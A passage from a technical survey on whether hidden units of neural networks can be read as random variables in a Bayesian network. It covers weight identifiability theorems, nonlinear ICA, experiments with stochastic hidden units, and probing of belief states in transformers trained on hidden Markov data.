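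ReLUs don't allow the sign change, but they do allow the rescaling of weights described earlier. Rescaling is less harmless because it changes the amount of noise in Shen and Cremers's model.

### Sussmann's theorem

In 1992 Sussmann proved that renumbering and sign changes are the only ways to alter the weights of a tanh network with one hidden layer without altering its function, as long as no unit is redundant. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, write the network as

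f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and give three conditions for having no redundant units:

- every unit has a nonzero incoming weight, since otherwise its activation is constant
- every unit has a nonzero outgoing weight
- no two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or the same ones with all the signs reversed

If two networks meet these conditions and compute the same function, even if only on a small open region of inputs, they have the same number of hidden units and the same weights, except that the units may be numbered differently and some signs may be flipped.

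The proof relies on the fact that tanh units with different incoming weights are linearly independent: no weighted sum of them is constant unless all the weights are zero. If two networks compute the same function, their difference is a weighted sum of tanh units that equals zero everywhere. A unit with no counterpart in the other network would then need an outgoing weight of zero, which the conditions rule out, so every unit has a counterpart. The argument also holds with a sigmoid at the output, because we can invert the sigmoid to recover the weighted sum it received.

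Redundant units allow far more freedom. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, shows that the equivalent settings then form continuous paths instead of separate points. For example, if two units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. This matters for the Bayesian reading. Take two identical sigmoid units with activations of 0.5, feeding an output with a bias of −2:

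| Outgoing weights | Forward pass | Exact probability in the Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 0.881 | 0.558 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.881 | 0.720 |
| 100 and −92 | 0.881 | 0.529 |

The three networks compute the same function but correspond to different Bayesian networks. Weights picked at random almost never produce exact redundancy, but Farrugia-Roberts points out that training doesn't pick weights at random and may favour redundant solutions because they are simple.

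Fefferman and Markel extended the theorem to tanh networks with several hidden layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*. They assume, among other things, that no bias is zero and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. The proof extends the network's function to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at certain points. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), the pattern of these points encodes the depth, the layout and all the weights.

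In practice we might only know that two networks compute nearly the same function. This is weaker than knowing that the functions are equal, since a network's weights can grow without limit while its function approaches zero. Bioli and colleagues proved that the weights stay bounded if a sequence of networks approaches the function of a target network that has no redundant units and the same number of hidden units. By Sussmann's theorem, the weights then also approach those of the target, up to renumbering and sign. The result doesn't establish how close the functions must be before the weights are close, and it doesn't cover wider networks.

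### What the theorem leaves open

A dataset gives outputs at a limited number of inputs. Consider a hallway light with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. There are only four possible inputs, and two quite different networks handle all of them:

| Switches up | Network A: at least one up | Network A: both up | Network B: only the first up | Network B: only the second up | Light |
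|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | On |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Off |

Network A turns the light on if its first hidden unit is on and its second is off. Network B turns it on if either hidden unit is on. With sigmoid units and weights of 20 or −20, both networks are within 0.001 of the right answer for every input. Their Bayesian networks are just as accurate, because the hidden variables are nearly certain. No amount of data about the four settings can favour one network over the other.

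This doesn't contradict Sussmann's theorem, because the two functions differ at points between the four inputs. If we enter 0.5 for both switches, network A turns the light on and network B leaves it off. The data never include this input because no real switch is in that position.

Knowing the weights exactly would still not tell us which random variable a unit represents. An activation of 0.3 could be the average of a 0/1 variable or the fixed value of one of Buntine's deterministic nodes. Schlesinger notes that the deterministic option works for any function at all:

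f(x) = E[y], where y = f(x) with probability 1

This formula makes the number of letters in a word the "expected value" of a random variable. So we learn nothing about a unit from its output being an average until we restrict the variable to particular values, such as 0 and 1, and we choose that restriction ourselves.

### Different causes, identical data

The hidden variables in a generative model are supposed to be the causes of the data, but even unlimited data may not reveal them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never give the same distribution of observations. Identifiability is a property of the model, so neither a better algorithm nor more data can change it.

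They give the example of a simulated coin. The computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least 0. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, but so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. After a million tosses we would know the ratio μ/σ precisely, but we still couldn't tell how large μ is.

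With two latent variables there is a more serious problem. Suppose that pupils' scores on two tests, measured in points above or below the average, depend on two independent abilities, s₁ and s₂. Each ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

reading = 10s₁ + 5s₂
arithmetic = 5s₁ + 10s₂

It is natural to call s₁ verbal ability and s₂ numerical ability. Now define two new variables, u = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂ and v = −0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂. In terms of these, the same scores are

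reading = 11u − 2v
arithmetic = 10u + 5v

This looks like a different theory, in which a general ability u largely determines both scores and v makes a small adjustment. The new variables are also independent bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reason is that the joint density of s₁ and s₂,

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

depends only on the distance from the origin, and going from (s₁, s₂) to (u, v) is a rotation, which preserves distances. Both theories predict a standard deviation of about 11.2 points on each test and a correlation of 0.8. They agree on every other statistic too, so no set of test scores can distinguish them. Statisticians have known about this problem in factor analysis for decades.

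For linear models like this one, the problem goes away if the latent variables do not follow bell curves. Two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and we can see when a square has been rotated. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the shape of the distribution in this way to recover the latent variables up to their order, sign and scale. It can separate mixed signals, such as activity from different sources in the brain. We can also partly test the assumption by checking whether the recovered components follow bell curves.

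### Why independence is not enough

ICA's guarantee depends on the restriction to linear functions, and neural networks are nonlinear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if any mixing function is allowed.

One construction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues credit to Darmois, uses only percentiles. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂, define

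z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight, z is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so z is independent of height. We can recover weight from height and z, so height and z are independent latent variables that generate the data perfectly. But we could equally have started with weight and used the height percentile among people of the same weight, or started with some mixture of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes that independence alone would lead to the absurd result that any observed variable counts as a component.

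The construction requires independent observations with no order in time. It also requires that the function from latent variables to data be unrestricted.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about representations in which each variable is supposed to track one cause. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new variables that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every old variable.

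The proof extends the rotation argument to variables that don't follow bell curves. It converts each latent variable to its percentile, converts the percentiles to values on a bell curve, rotates those values, and then reverses the two conversions. For example, if two variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this procedure, with the rotation used for the test scores, turns the pair (0.5, 0.9) into (0.78, 0.85). Increasing the first old variable to 0.7 and keeping the second at 0.9 gives (0.88, 0.76), so both new variables change. A generative network can undo the transformation in its first step and then produce the same data as before.

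This is a problem for the variational autoencoder, which, like the Helmholtz machine, trains a generative network and a recognition network together. Several variants encourage the latent variables to be independent, in the hope that each will match a separate cause. But the original and the transformed variables are equally independent, so independence can't distinguish them. Locatello and colleagues conclude that matching latent variables to causes requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless in practice.

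One option is to restrict the function that generates the data. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf proved in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that the latent variables are identifiable if this function is a conformal map, which can stretch and bend space but preserves angles at each point. Very few functions qualify when there are as many latent variables as observed ones and at least three of each. We also have little reason to expect that, for example, a camera turns an object's position and colour into pixels through a conformal map.

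### Adding an observed variable

A more flexible approach allows almost any generating function but requires an extra observation, called an auxiliary variable, that changes the distribution of the latent variables. It could be the time of a recording, the hospital where a patient was treated, or a class label. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the latent variables are independent of each other given the auxiliary variable, and that their distributions belong to a broad class called exponential families. It also assumes that different latent values always produce different data before noise is added.

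A simple version of the proof, which Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch, uses data from several time segments. In segment τ, the log-density of latent variable sᵢ is

bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ) + constant

where only the number λ_τ,ᵢ and the constant change from segment to segment. Now compare how probable the same observation x is in segment τ and in segment 0:

log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ (λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ) + constant

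The unknown generating function affects both densities on the left in the same way, so its direct contribution cancels. This leaves one linear equation in the quantities qᵢ(sᵢ) for each extra segment. Any other model that fits the data must satisfy equations with the same left-hand sides. Therefore, if there are more segments than latent variables and the segments differ enough from each other, the two models' quantities are linear functions of each other.

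The independence of the latent variables can often reduce this linear relationship to a renumbering. Each recovered quantity then corresponds to a single latent variable, which is much more than we could recover without the auxiliary variable. But we recover qᵢ(sᵢ), which may contain less information than sᵢ. If the latent variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and only their variances change, q(s) is s², so we can't distinguish 2 from −2. If only their means change, q(s) is s, but the rotation problem returns and we may recover only mixtures of the variables.

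We can check some of these assumptions. We can easily see whether the data change from one segment to another. With many more segments than latent variables, the model also implies that all the differences in log-density are weighted sums of the same few functions. Data could contradict this in principle, although estimating densities for something like images is very hard. We can't directly check whether the actual causes are independent within each segment. Two diseases that share a risk factor would violate this assumption, and we couldn't measure their correlation because we don't observe the diseases.

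With time series, we can sometimes recover the latent variables without an auxiliary variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe results for the case where each latent variable depends on its own past but is independent of the others at every time lag. If each variable depends strongly enough on its past, we can recover it up to a transformation that preserves or reverses the order of its values.

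### Learning from class labels

These theorems are about models built to recover latent variables. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a result for an ordinary classifier. They assume that each input x comes from a list of d latent numbers, z, whose squares add up to 1, so that z is a point on a sphere. Each class c has its own centre v_c on the sphere, and points from that class cluster around it with density proportional to

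exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩)

Here ⟨v_c, z⟩ is the dot product of v_c and z, and κ sets how tight the clusters are. The classifier's last hidden layer has d units, and its output layer is linear, followed by a softmax. If training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, the activations in the last hidden layer are a linear function of z.

We can see why by comparing the true class probabilities with the classifier's outputs. If the classes are equally common, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of classes c and k is κ⟨v_c − v_k, z⟩. In the classifier it is β⟨w_c − w_k, f(x)⟩, where f(x) is the list of hidden activations, w_c holds the output weights for class c, and β is a scale factor. At the lowest loss these are equal:

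β⟨w_c − w_k, f(x)⟩ = κ⟨v_c − v_k, z⟩

If enough classes point in different directions, we can solve these equations for f(x), and the solution is linear in z. Five latent variables require at least six classes.

Under the theorem, the data determine the space that the latent variables span, but not the individual variables. If one latent variable is an object's size and another is its brightness, one hidden unit could compute 0.7 × size − 0.4 × brightness and another could compute a different mixture. Separating the variables would require stronger assumptions, because rotating z and all the class centres together produces the same data, as in the test-score example. Someone who has measurements of size can use linear regression to find the combination of units that gives size, but the theorem doesn't identify that combination.

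It also covers only the last hidden layer. Hyvärinen and colleagues leave the identifiability of intermediate layers to future research, though they cite proofs for some architectures. An earlier theorem by Roeder and colleagues differs because it relates the representations of two trained models only to each other, so the two could match and still misrepresent the causes.

The assumptions are hard to check and in some respects implausible. All the classes have to be equally tightly clustered, with the same spread in every direction around each centre. The formula also gives every point on the sphere some probability under every class, so any picture of a cat has some chance of being labelled "truck". But in many real datasets the picture practically determines the label. A flexible network can then keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger, so the minimum that the theorem requires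 doesn't exist.

Even when the assumptions hold, training may not get close to the minimum. In simulations by Reizinger and colleagues, a linear readout of the hidden activations explained 99.8% of the variation in the latent variables when there were five of them. It explained only 82% when there were twenty, and 66% when there were five in much tighter clusters.

### What an interpreter gains

If a model is identifiable, two people who fit it to enough data will find the same latent variables, up to known changes such as renumbering, so their descriptions of those variables won't depend on the random numbers used to start training. Without identifiability, one person could report verbal and numerical ability while another reports general ability and an adjustment, with both models fitting the data perfectly. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it futile to interpret the quantities in an unidentifiable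 model.

That is right for claims about what caused the data, but too strong for claims about how a particular network works. In network A, one hidden unit is on exactly when both switches are up. Trying the four switch settings confirms this, and it remains true even though network B fits the data equally well. But this doesn't show that the hallway's wiring contains a part that detects when both switches are up.

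Identifiability also doesn't make a variable understandable. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that linear ICA often finds meaningful components, but that the components found by deep networks are often very difficult to interpret, because the functions that compute them are hard to understand or visualise. They suggest such a component could still be useful, for example as a biomarker that helps predict a disease, even if nobody knows what it measures.

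A recovered variable is a list of numbers, one for each observation, and the theorems don't establish what it represents. Suppose a variable recovered from medical scans is high in older patients and in patients with heart disease. It might reflect age, the disease, or something else associated with both. To find out, someone has to compare it with information from outside the model, such as scans of healthy old people and of young people with heart disease.

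## Experiments that treat hidden units as random variables

We can run a neural network as its corresponding Bayesian network by drawing a 0 or a 1 for each hidden unit, layer by layer, and averaging the outputs over many runs. Random hidden units often reduce overfitting, and they let a network produce different outputs for the same input. Their effect on the accuracy of predicted probabilities is mixed. Nearly all of these experiments evaluate only the outputs, so they provide little evidence about what any hidden unit means.

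### Running an ordinary network with random units

The simplest experiment makes the hidden units random only at test time. Raiko, Berglund and colleagues (2014), in *Techniques for Learning Binary Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, trained sigmoid networks with two hidden layers of 200 units to classify handwritten digits. With the ordinary forward pass, the error rate was 1.51%. When they instead sampled each hidden unit as 0 or 1 and averaged over 100 samples, the error rate rose to 1.80%.

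This is a small loss, considering how far the forward pass was from the Bayesian network's class probabilities in the LeNet measurements by Shekhovtsov and colleagues. Both findings can hold because the error rate depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If the forward pass gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and the Bayesian network gives it 0.4, both classify the image correctly as long as the Bayesian network gives no other digit more than 0.4.

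### Training on samples

Schlesinger trained the Bayesian network itself, with an algorithm that differs from ordinary backpropagation mainly in the forward pass:

1. Starting from the input, draw a random value for each unit, one layer at a time, up to and including the output ŷ.
2. Compare ŷ with the correct output y and send the error back through the network as usual.
3. Change each weight into a sigmoid output unit in proportion to ẑ(y − ŷ), where ẑ is the sampled value of the hidden unit at the other end. For a weight into a hidden unit, use ẑ·δ·σ′(t), where δ is the error that reaches the unit and σ′(t) is the slope of the sigmoid at its total t.

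A value that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the algorithm uses the slope of its average, which makes the gradient approximate. In the earlier network with one hidden variable, a weight of 8 and a bias of −2, a small increase in the hidden unit's total raises the exact probability of a positive output by 0.220 times that increase. Backpropagation through samples gives 0.107 on average, less than half the true figure. With a weight of 0.8 and a bias of −0.2, the exact figure is 0.049 and backpropagation gives 0.048 on average.

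Schlesinger tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 85.1% | 67.5% | 17.6 |
| Sigmoid, Bayesian | 79.5% | 69.6% | 9.9 |
| ReLU as a sum of sigmoids, ordinary | 79.3% | 71.5% | 7.8 |
| ReLU as a sum of sigmoids, Bayesian | 79.1% | 72.6% | 6.5 |
| ReLU, ordinary | 95.0% | 74.3% | 20.7 |

Random units raised test accuracy by 2.1 points in the sigmoid network and by 1.1 points in the approximated ReLU network. Schlesinger puts more emphasis on the reduced gap between training and test accuracy. But in the sigmoid network, 5.6 points of the 7.7-point reduction came from lower training accuracy. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted badly but still classified the test photographs most accurately.

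The second task was to separate horses from their backgrounds in 328 small pictures, using networks of various depths and training sets of various sizes. The Bayesian version always had a smaller gap between training and test scores and usually had a better test score, though its advantage shrank as the training set grew. The random units seem to have acted mainly as a regulariser, limiting overfitting. The scores can't reflect the Bayesian network's ability to represent dependence between pixels, because Schlesinger labelled each pixel according to its own probability.

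He also blurred one training picture and added noise to it, and the Bayesian network's segmentation deteriorated more slowly. He used Gibbs sampling on a blurred version of the same picture to show how a user's marks affect other pixels, so both demonstrations use only one example.

### Why one sample is not enough

The algorithm draws one sample per training example and tries to maximise the average of log p(y | z), where z is the sampled pattern. This average is a lower bound on log p(y | x), the quantity we want to maximise. Raiko and colleagues had already proved that a random hidden unit never scores better on the one-sample objective than the best deterministic one.

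Suppose that y is 1 in 60% of cases, whatever the input, and that a hidden variable z determines the predicted probability that y = 1, which is 0.9 when z = 1 and 0.1 when z = 0. If z is 1 with probability 0.625, the Bayesian network predicts y = 1 with probability 0.6, and its average log-likelihood is −0.67. If z is always 1, the average log-likelihood falls to −0.98. However, the one-sample objective scores each sample as if it were the whole prediction. It gives the random version −1.15 and the deterministic version −0.98, so training would remove the randomness that made the prediction correct.

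Training on single samples tends to make hidden variables nearly certain, and the forward pass is then close to the Bayesian network.

Averaging the probabilities over several samples before taking the logarithm reduces the problem. Raiko and colleagues tried this with a training method almost identical to Schlesinger's. Their networks predicted the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, and the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 59.8 with one sample to 53.8 with twenty.

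### Sampling only some of the units

Shen and Cremers proposed a compromise called partially collapsed feed-forward inference. Each training pass draws values for a random subset of units and computes ordinary activations for the rest. A sample rate of 0 gives the usual forward pass, and a rate of 1 gives a complete sample from the Bayesian network.

For ReLUs, they draw from the bell curve that their derivation assigns to the unit. The sampled value is

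max(0, t + tanh(t) · ε)

where t is the unit's total and ε is standard random noise. We can differentiate this formula with respect to t once ε is fixed, so ReLUs don't need the approximate slope that 0/1 variables do.

The main comparison was with dropout. Dropout can remove any activation, even when the unit's value is nearly certain, whereas sampling a binary unit with an activation of 0.99 almost always gives 1. On small pictures of digits and clothing, the two methods performed about equally well in a network with two hidden layers. In a residual network on CIFAR-10, partial sampling helped at a wide range of rates, while dropout helped only at a rate of 0.1. The most accurate network used a sample rate of 0.3, mixing sampled values with ordinary activations.

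They also tested a recurrent network that reads a digit one pixel at a time, either in the normal order or in a fixed scrambled order ("permuted MNIST"):

| Training method | Accuracy, scrambled order | Accuracy, normal order |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.9045 | 0.9841 |
| Dropout | 0.9203 | 0.9830 |
| Partial sampling | 0.9145 | 0.9842 |

In the scrambled task, partial sampling gained one percentage point and dropout gained 1.6. In the normal order, partial sampling and no regularisation differed by 0.0001, or one image in a test set of 10,000. These results, averaged over three runs, support Shen and Cremers's modest conclusion that partial sampling is a useful regulariser, comparable to dropout and somewhat more consistent.

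### Fine-tuning with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The samples so far depend only on the input. During training we also know the correct output, which is evidence about the hidden variables. Gibbs sampling can use that evidence, but it updates one 0/1 variable at a time. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can update all the variables at once, though it needs continuous variables.

Li and colleagues get continuous variables from their infinite tree, which replaces each hidden variable with many copies. They stop at a finite number of copies, L, and let the hidden variable h be the average of the copies. If each copy is 1 with probability p, then h approximately follows a bell curve with

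mean p and variance p(1 − p)/L

For p = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.14 when L = 10 and 0.014 when L = 1,000. A large L therefore gives results close to the forward pass, and a small L brings the method closer to Gibbs sampling in the original Bayesian network. But L can't be too small, because the bell curve poorly approximates the average of one or two copies.

The sampler treats the hidden values as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the values are probable, given the input and the correct output. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for a few steps, and accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. After each move, a gradient step changes the weights to make the sampled values and the correct output more probable.

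Li and colleagues generated data from small Bayesian networks with four binary inputs, two hidden layers of four variables and one output. They trained a neural network on the data in the ordinary way, fine-tuned it for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and measured how far its predicted probabilities were from the true ones. The table gives the mean absolute error over 100 repetitions, with L = 10 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo:

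| Size of the true weights | Ordinary training, 100 epochs | Ordinary training, 1,000 epochs | 1,000 epochs, then Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1,000 epochs, then Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0066 | 0.0344 | 0.0235 | 0.0367 |
| 1 | 0.0229 | 0.0426 | 0.0331 | 0.0336 |
| 3 | 0.0728 | 0.0283 | 0.0330 | 0.0326 |
| 10 | 0.1860 | 0.0549 | 0.0726 | 0.0797 |

Fine-tuning after 1,000 epochs helped when the true weights were weak and did harm when they were strong. This is disappointing because the forward pass and the Bayesian network differ most when the weights are strong, so a more faithful method should help most there. Twenty epochs may have been too few for the samplers to work well.

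For weak weights, ordinary training for 1,000 epochs overfitted. Fine-tuning with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then reduced the error, but simply stopping ordinary training at 100 epochs took less computation and gave a much smaller error. Fine-tuning the 100-epoch network improved it only slightly, from 0.0066 to 0.0053 for the weakest weights.

The results on real data were similarly uneven. Covertype is a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land, and Li and colleagues made two yes-or-no tasks from it, each with 1,000 examples. Here nobody knows the true probabilities, so they measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the proportion that were correct. With L = 10, the results were:

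| Task and ordinary training | Before fine-tuning | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, 100 epochs | 4.21% | 2.35% | 4.23% |
| First task, 1,000 epochs | 10.85% | 6.88% | 8.51% |
| Second task, 100 epochs | 4.27% | 7.72% | 7.80% |
| Second task, 1,000 epochs | 6.63% | 5.23% | 14.67% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo helped in three of the four cases. However, each test set had only 200 examples, so even a perfectly calibrated model can have an error of several percentage points by chance.

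The method is also slow, even for networks with a handful of hidden units. In the runs with the weakest weights, an epoch of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took about 500 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training, and Gibbs sampling took about four times as long as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Random hidden units have a clearer advantage when one input has several correct outputs. For example, the top half of a handwritten digit may fit two different digits. An ordinary network trained to predict the pixels of the bottom half produces one set of pixel probabilities that blends the two possible bottom halves. A network with random units can complete one digit in one sample and the other in the next.

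*Learning Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks* (Tang and Salakhutdinov, 2013) combined random and deterministic units in the same layers. If all the hidden units were 0 or 1, a change in the input could change only the probability of each hidden pattern, not the output that pattern produces. Deterministic units let that output vary smoothly with the input. On each of three artificial tasks with several correct outputs per input, the mixed network fitted the test data better than a fully random one.

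Tang and Salakhutdinov's training method draws about 30 hidden patterns for an input and weights each one by how well it predicts the correct output. Training then makes the patterns that predict well more likely for that input, and makes their predictions more accurate. When they trained a network to predict a person's range of facial expressions from their average face, it achieved an average log-probability of 1,534 on new people, compared with 1,406 for the best of three other types of model.

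Raiko and colleagues suspected that the deterministic units were doing most of the work. They built a mixed network with 40 random and 160 deterministic units per layer, then a second version in which every random unit was a fair coin flip that ignored the input. Lower scores are better in both tasks:

| Network | Bottom halves of digits | Facial expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4 | 35.3 |
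| Ordinary training, random units at test time | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| All hidden units random, trained with 20 samples | 53.8 | 26.3 |
| Mixed, learned probabilities | 58.4 | 35.5 |
| Mixed, coin flips | 52.0 | 21.4 |

The coin flips gave the best average score in both tasks. Their probabilities never change, so training doesn't have to send an error signal through a random 0 or 1, and the deterministic units can learn to turn the coin flips into different answers.

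In *Simplified Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017) trained a random network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters by starting from the weights of an ordinary trained network and converting it in stages.

### Random units since 2025

Recent work on random hidden units is mostly about more efficient hardware. If a unit outputs only 0 or 1, the next layer can add up weights without multiplying. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) uses random binary units for this reason. Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 would discard information that random draws preserve on average over many training inputs.

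Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025), in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, examined the error in backpropagation through samples. (Spiking networks are recurrent networks whose units send brief pulses, as nerve cells do.) They proved that the gradient is correct on average if, among other conditions, each unit's probability of being 1 is a linear function of the values it receives, the same kind of linearity that Shen and Cremers needed for the forward pass. Without this linearity, the error builds up from layer to layer, so Walker and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps each unit's total from varying much relative to its noise. They report that their networks match or exceed existing methods on image, gesture and speech tasks without the normalisation layers that such networks usually need.

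Zheng, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian*, get their randomness from magnetic components that switch unpredictably because of heat. During training, they pass a mean and a variance through each layer instead of sampling, much as Shekhovtsov and colleagues did. At test time, the units send random 0s and 1s over several time steps. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units classified handwritten digits with 98.80% accuracy after two steps and 99.16% after sixteen. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 94.84%, but most of its units were ordinary deterministic ones.

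These results make random units look much more practical than they did in 2017, when Schlesinger's best Bayesian network got 72.6% on CIFAR-10. But the architectures are so different that we can infer little from the comparison about the benefit of randomness itself.

### Whether the random units mean anything

Li and colleagues list three possible benefits of treating a neural network as a probability model: a clear statistical meaning for every variable, access to more inference algorithms, and better calibration. Their experiments address the second and third. They generated their artificial data from networks with known hidden variables, but compared only the output probabilities.

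Output scores can't settle the first point, because networks with different hidden units can get the same scores, like the two networks for the hallway light. Tests with several correct answers constrain the hidden units more, since some units must encode which answer the network chooses, but many different codes can do this.

In the coin-flip network, for example, each coin has a probability of exactly 0.5 and is independent of the input, so before we see an output it can't represent anything in the picture. The deterministic units might still learn to use one coin to choose between an open and a closed mouth. A person could then name what the coin means, but that meaning would come from how the rest of the network uses the coin and couldn't be inferred from its probability.

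Tang and Salakhutdinov came closest to examining the hidden units. They added the hidden features of their face network to the input of a separate classifier for seven expressions, such as happy and angry. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.4% for a linear classifier, and from 28.2% to 37.5% when a square covered three quarters of each picture. The features contained useful information about expressions, but that information could have been spread over many units. Tang and Salakhutdinov could have used the expression labels to check whether any single unit tracked happiness or anger, but they used them only to train and score the classifiers.

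## Experiments on data whose hidden variables are known

Researchers who generate the training data know its hidden variables and can look for them in a network's activations. Several such experiments have found that trained networks contain posterior probabilities that nobody trained them to produce. One transformer also represented five hidden variables almost entirely separately from each other. But the variables were mostly spread over many units, so these experiments support the Bayesian reading much more for whole layers than for single units.

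### Decoding, localising and intervening

In each experiment, researchers choose a probability model with latent variables, generate data from it, and train an ordinary network on the visible part. They then use the model to calculate the exact posterior probabilities of the latent variables for each input, and compare these with the network's activations.

The experiments compare the network's activations with the hidden variables of the model that generated the data. A match shows that the activations track the causes of the data. It doesn't show that Schlesinger's approximation is accurate, because the generating model may differ from the corresponding Bayesian network, whose weights come from the trained network. For someone who wants to understand the network, whether the activations track the causes probably matters more than whether the approximation is accurate.

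Suppose a medical network reads symptoms, and the exact posterior probabilities of flu and of a cold are p and q. If we can calculate p from a layer's activations, we have decoded it. Researchers usually do this with a probe, often a linear regression. If a single unit encodes only p, we have also localised it. Now suppose two hidden units have activations p + q and p − q. Half their sum is p, so a linear probe decodes p perfectly, but each unit responds to both diseases. We can therefore localise p to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, but not to a single unit.

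An intervention tests whether the network uses the representation we found. If we move the activations along the direction for flu, the output should change as the probability model predicts it would if flu were more probable. A unit can encode p exactly and still fail this test, for instance if all its outgoing weights are zero.

Decoding is the easiest result to get by accident. The posterior is a function of the input, so any layer that preserves the input contains the posterior in some form, even if the weights are random. Restricting the probe to linear functions helps, but we still need to compare the results with those from an untrained network and from the raw input. We should also test the probe on new inputs, and shuffle the posteriors among the inputs to see whether it can fit posteriors that don't match their inputs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, a 2026 benchmark for transformers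 trained on hidden-state data, requires stronger evidence. The claimed states must predict the transitions in new data, and interventions on a state must have effects specific to that state.

### Belief states in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, which produce a sequence of symbols from a hidden state that changes at random. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state then produces its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

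An ideal observer starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is A, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If B comes next, they become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Each set of three probabilities is called a belief state, and because they add up to 1, it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern.

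Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol. They then used linear regression to estimate the three probabilities from the transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The estimates from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream closely reproduced the fractal.

The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't simply a product of the architecture. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and shuffling the belief states made the pattern collapse to a point.

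Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other:

P(next symbol is A) = 0.659 × P(state 1) + 0.114

In the first process, any network that predicts the next symbol well has to produce numbers equivalent to the belief state. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, in which every third symbol depends on the two random bits before it. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it needed only for predicting later symbols.

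However, the regression recovered the belief states of this second process only when it used the activations of all the layers together. The task does not require a linear code, since a hand-built transformer solves it perfectly without one. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

### Directions that decode without steering

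The 2024 experiments only tested decoding. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) intervened on the trained Mess3 network. It moved the activations along the directions that the regression had found and compared the output with the next-symbol probabilities for the new belief state, but the output barely changed.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the activations by directions that are uncorrelated with each other, the regression weight for each direction is

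w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

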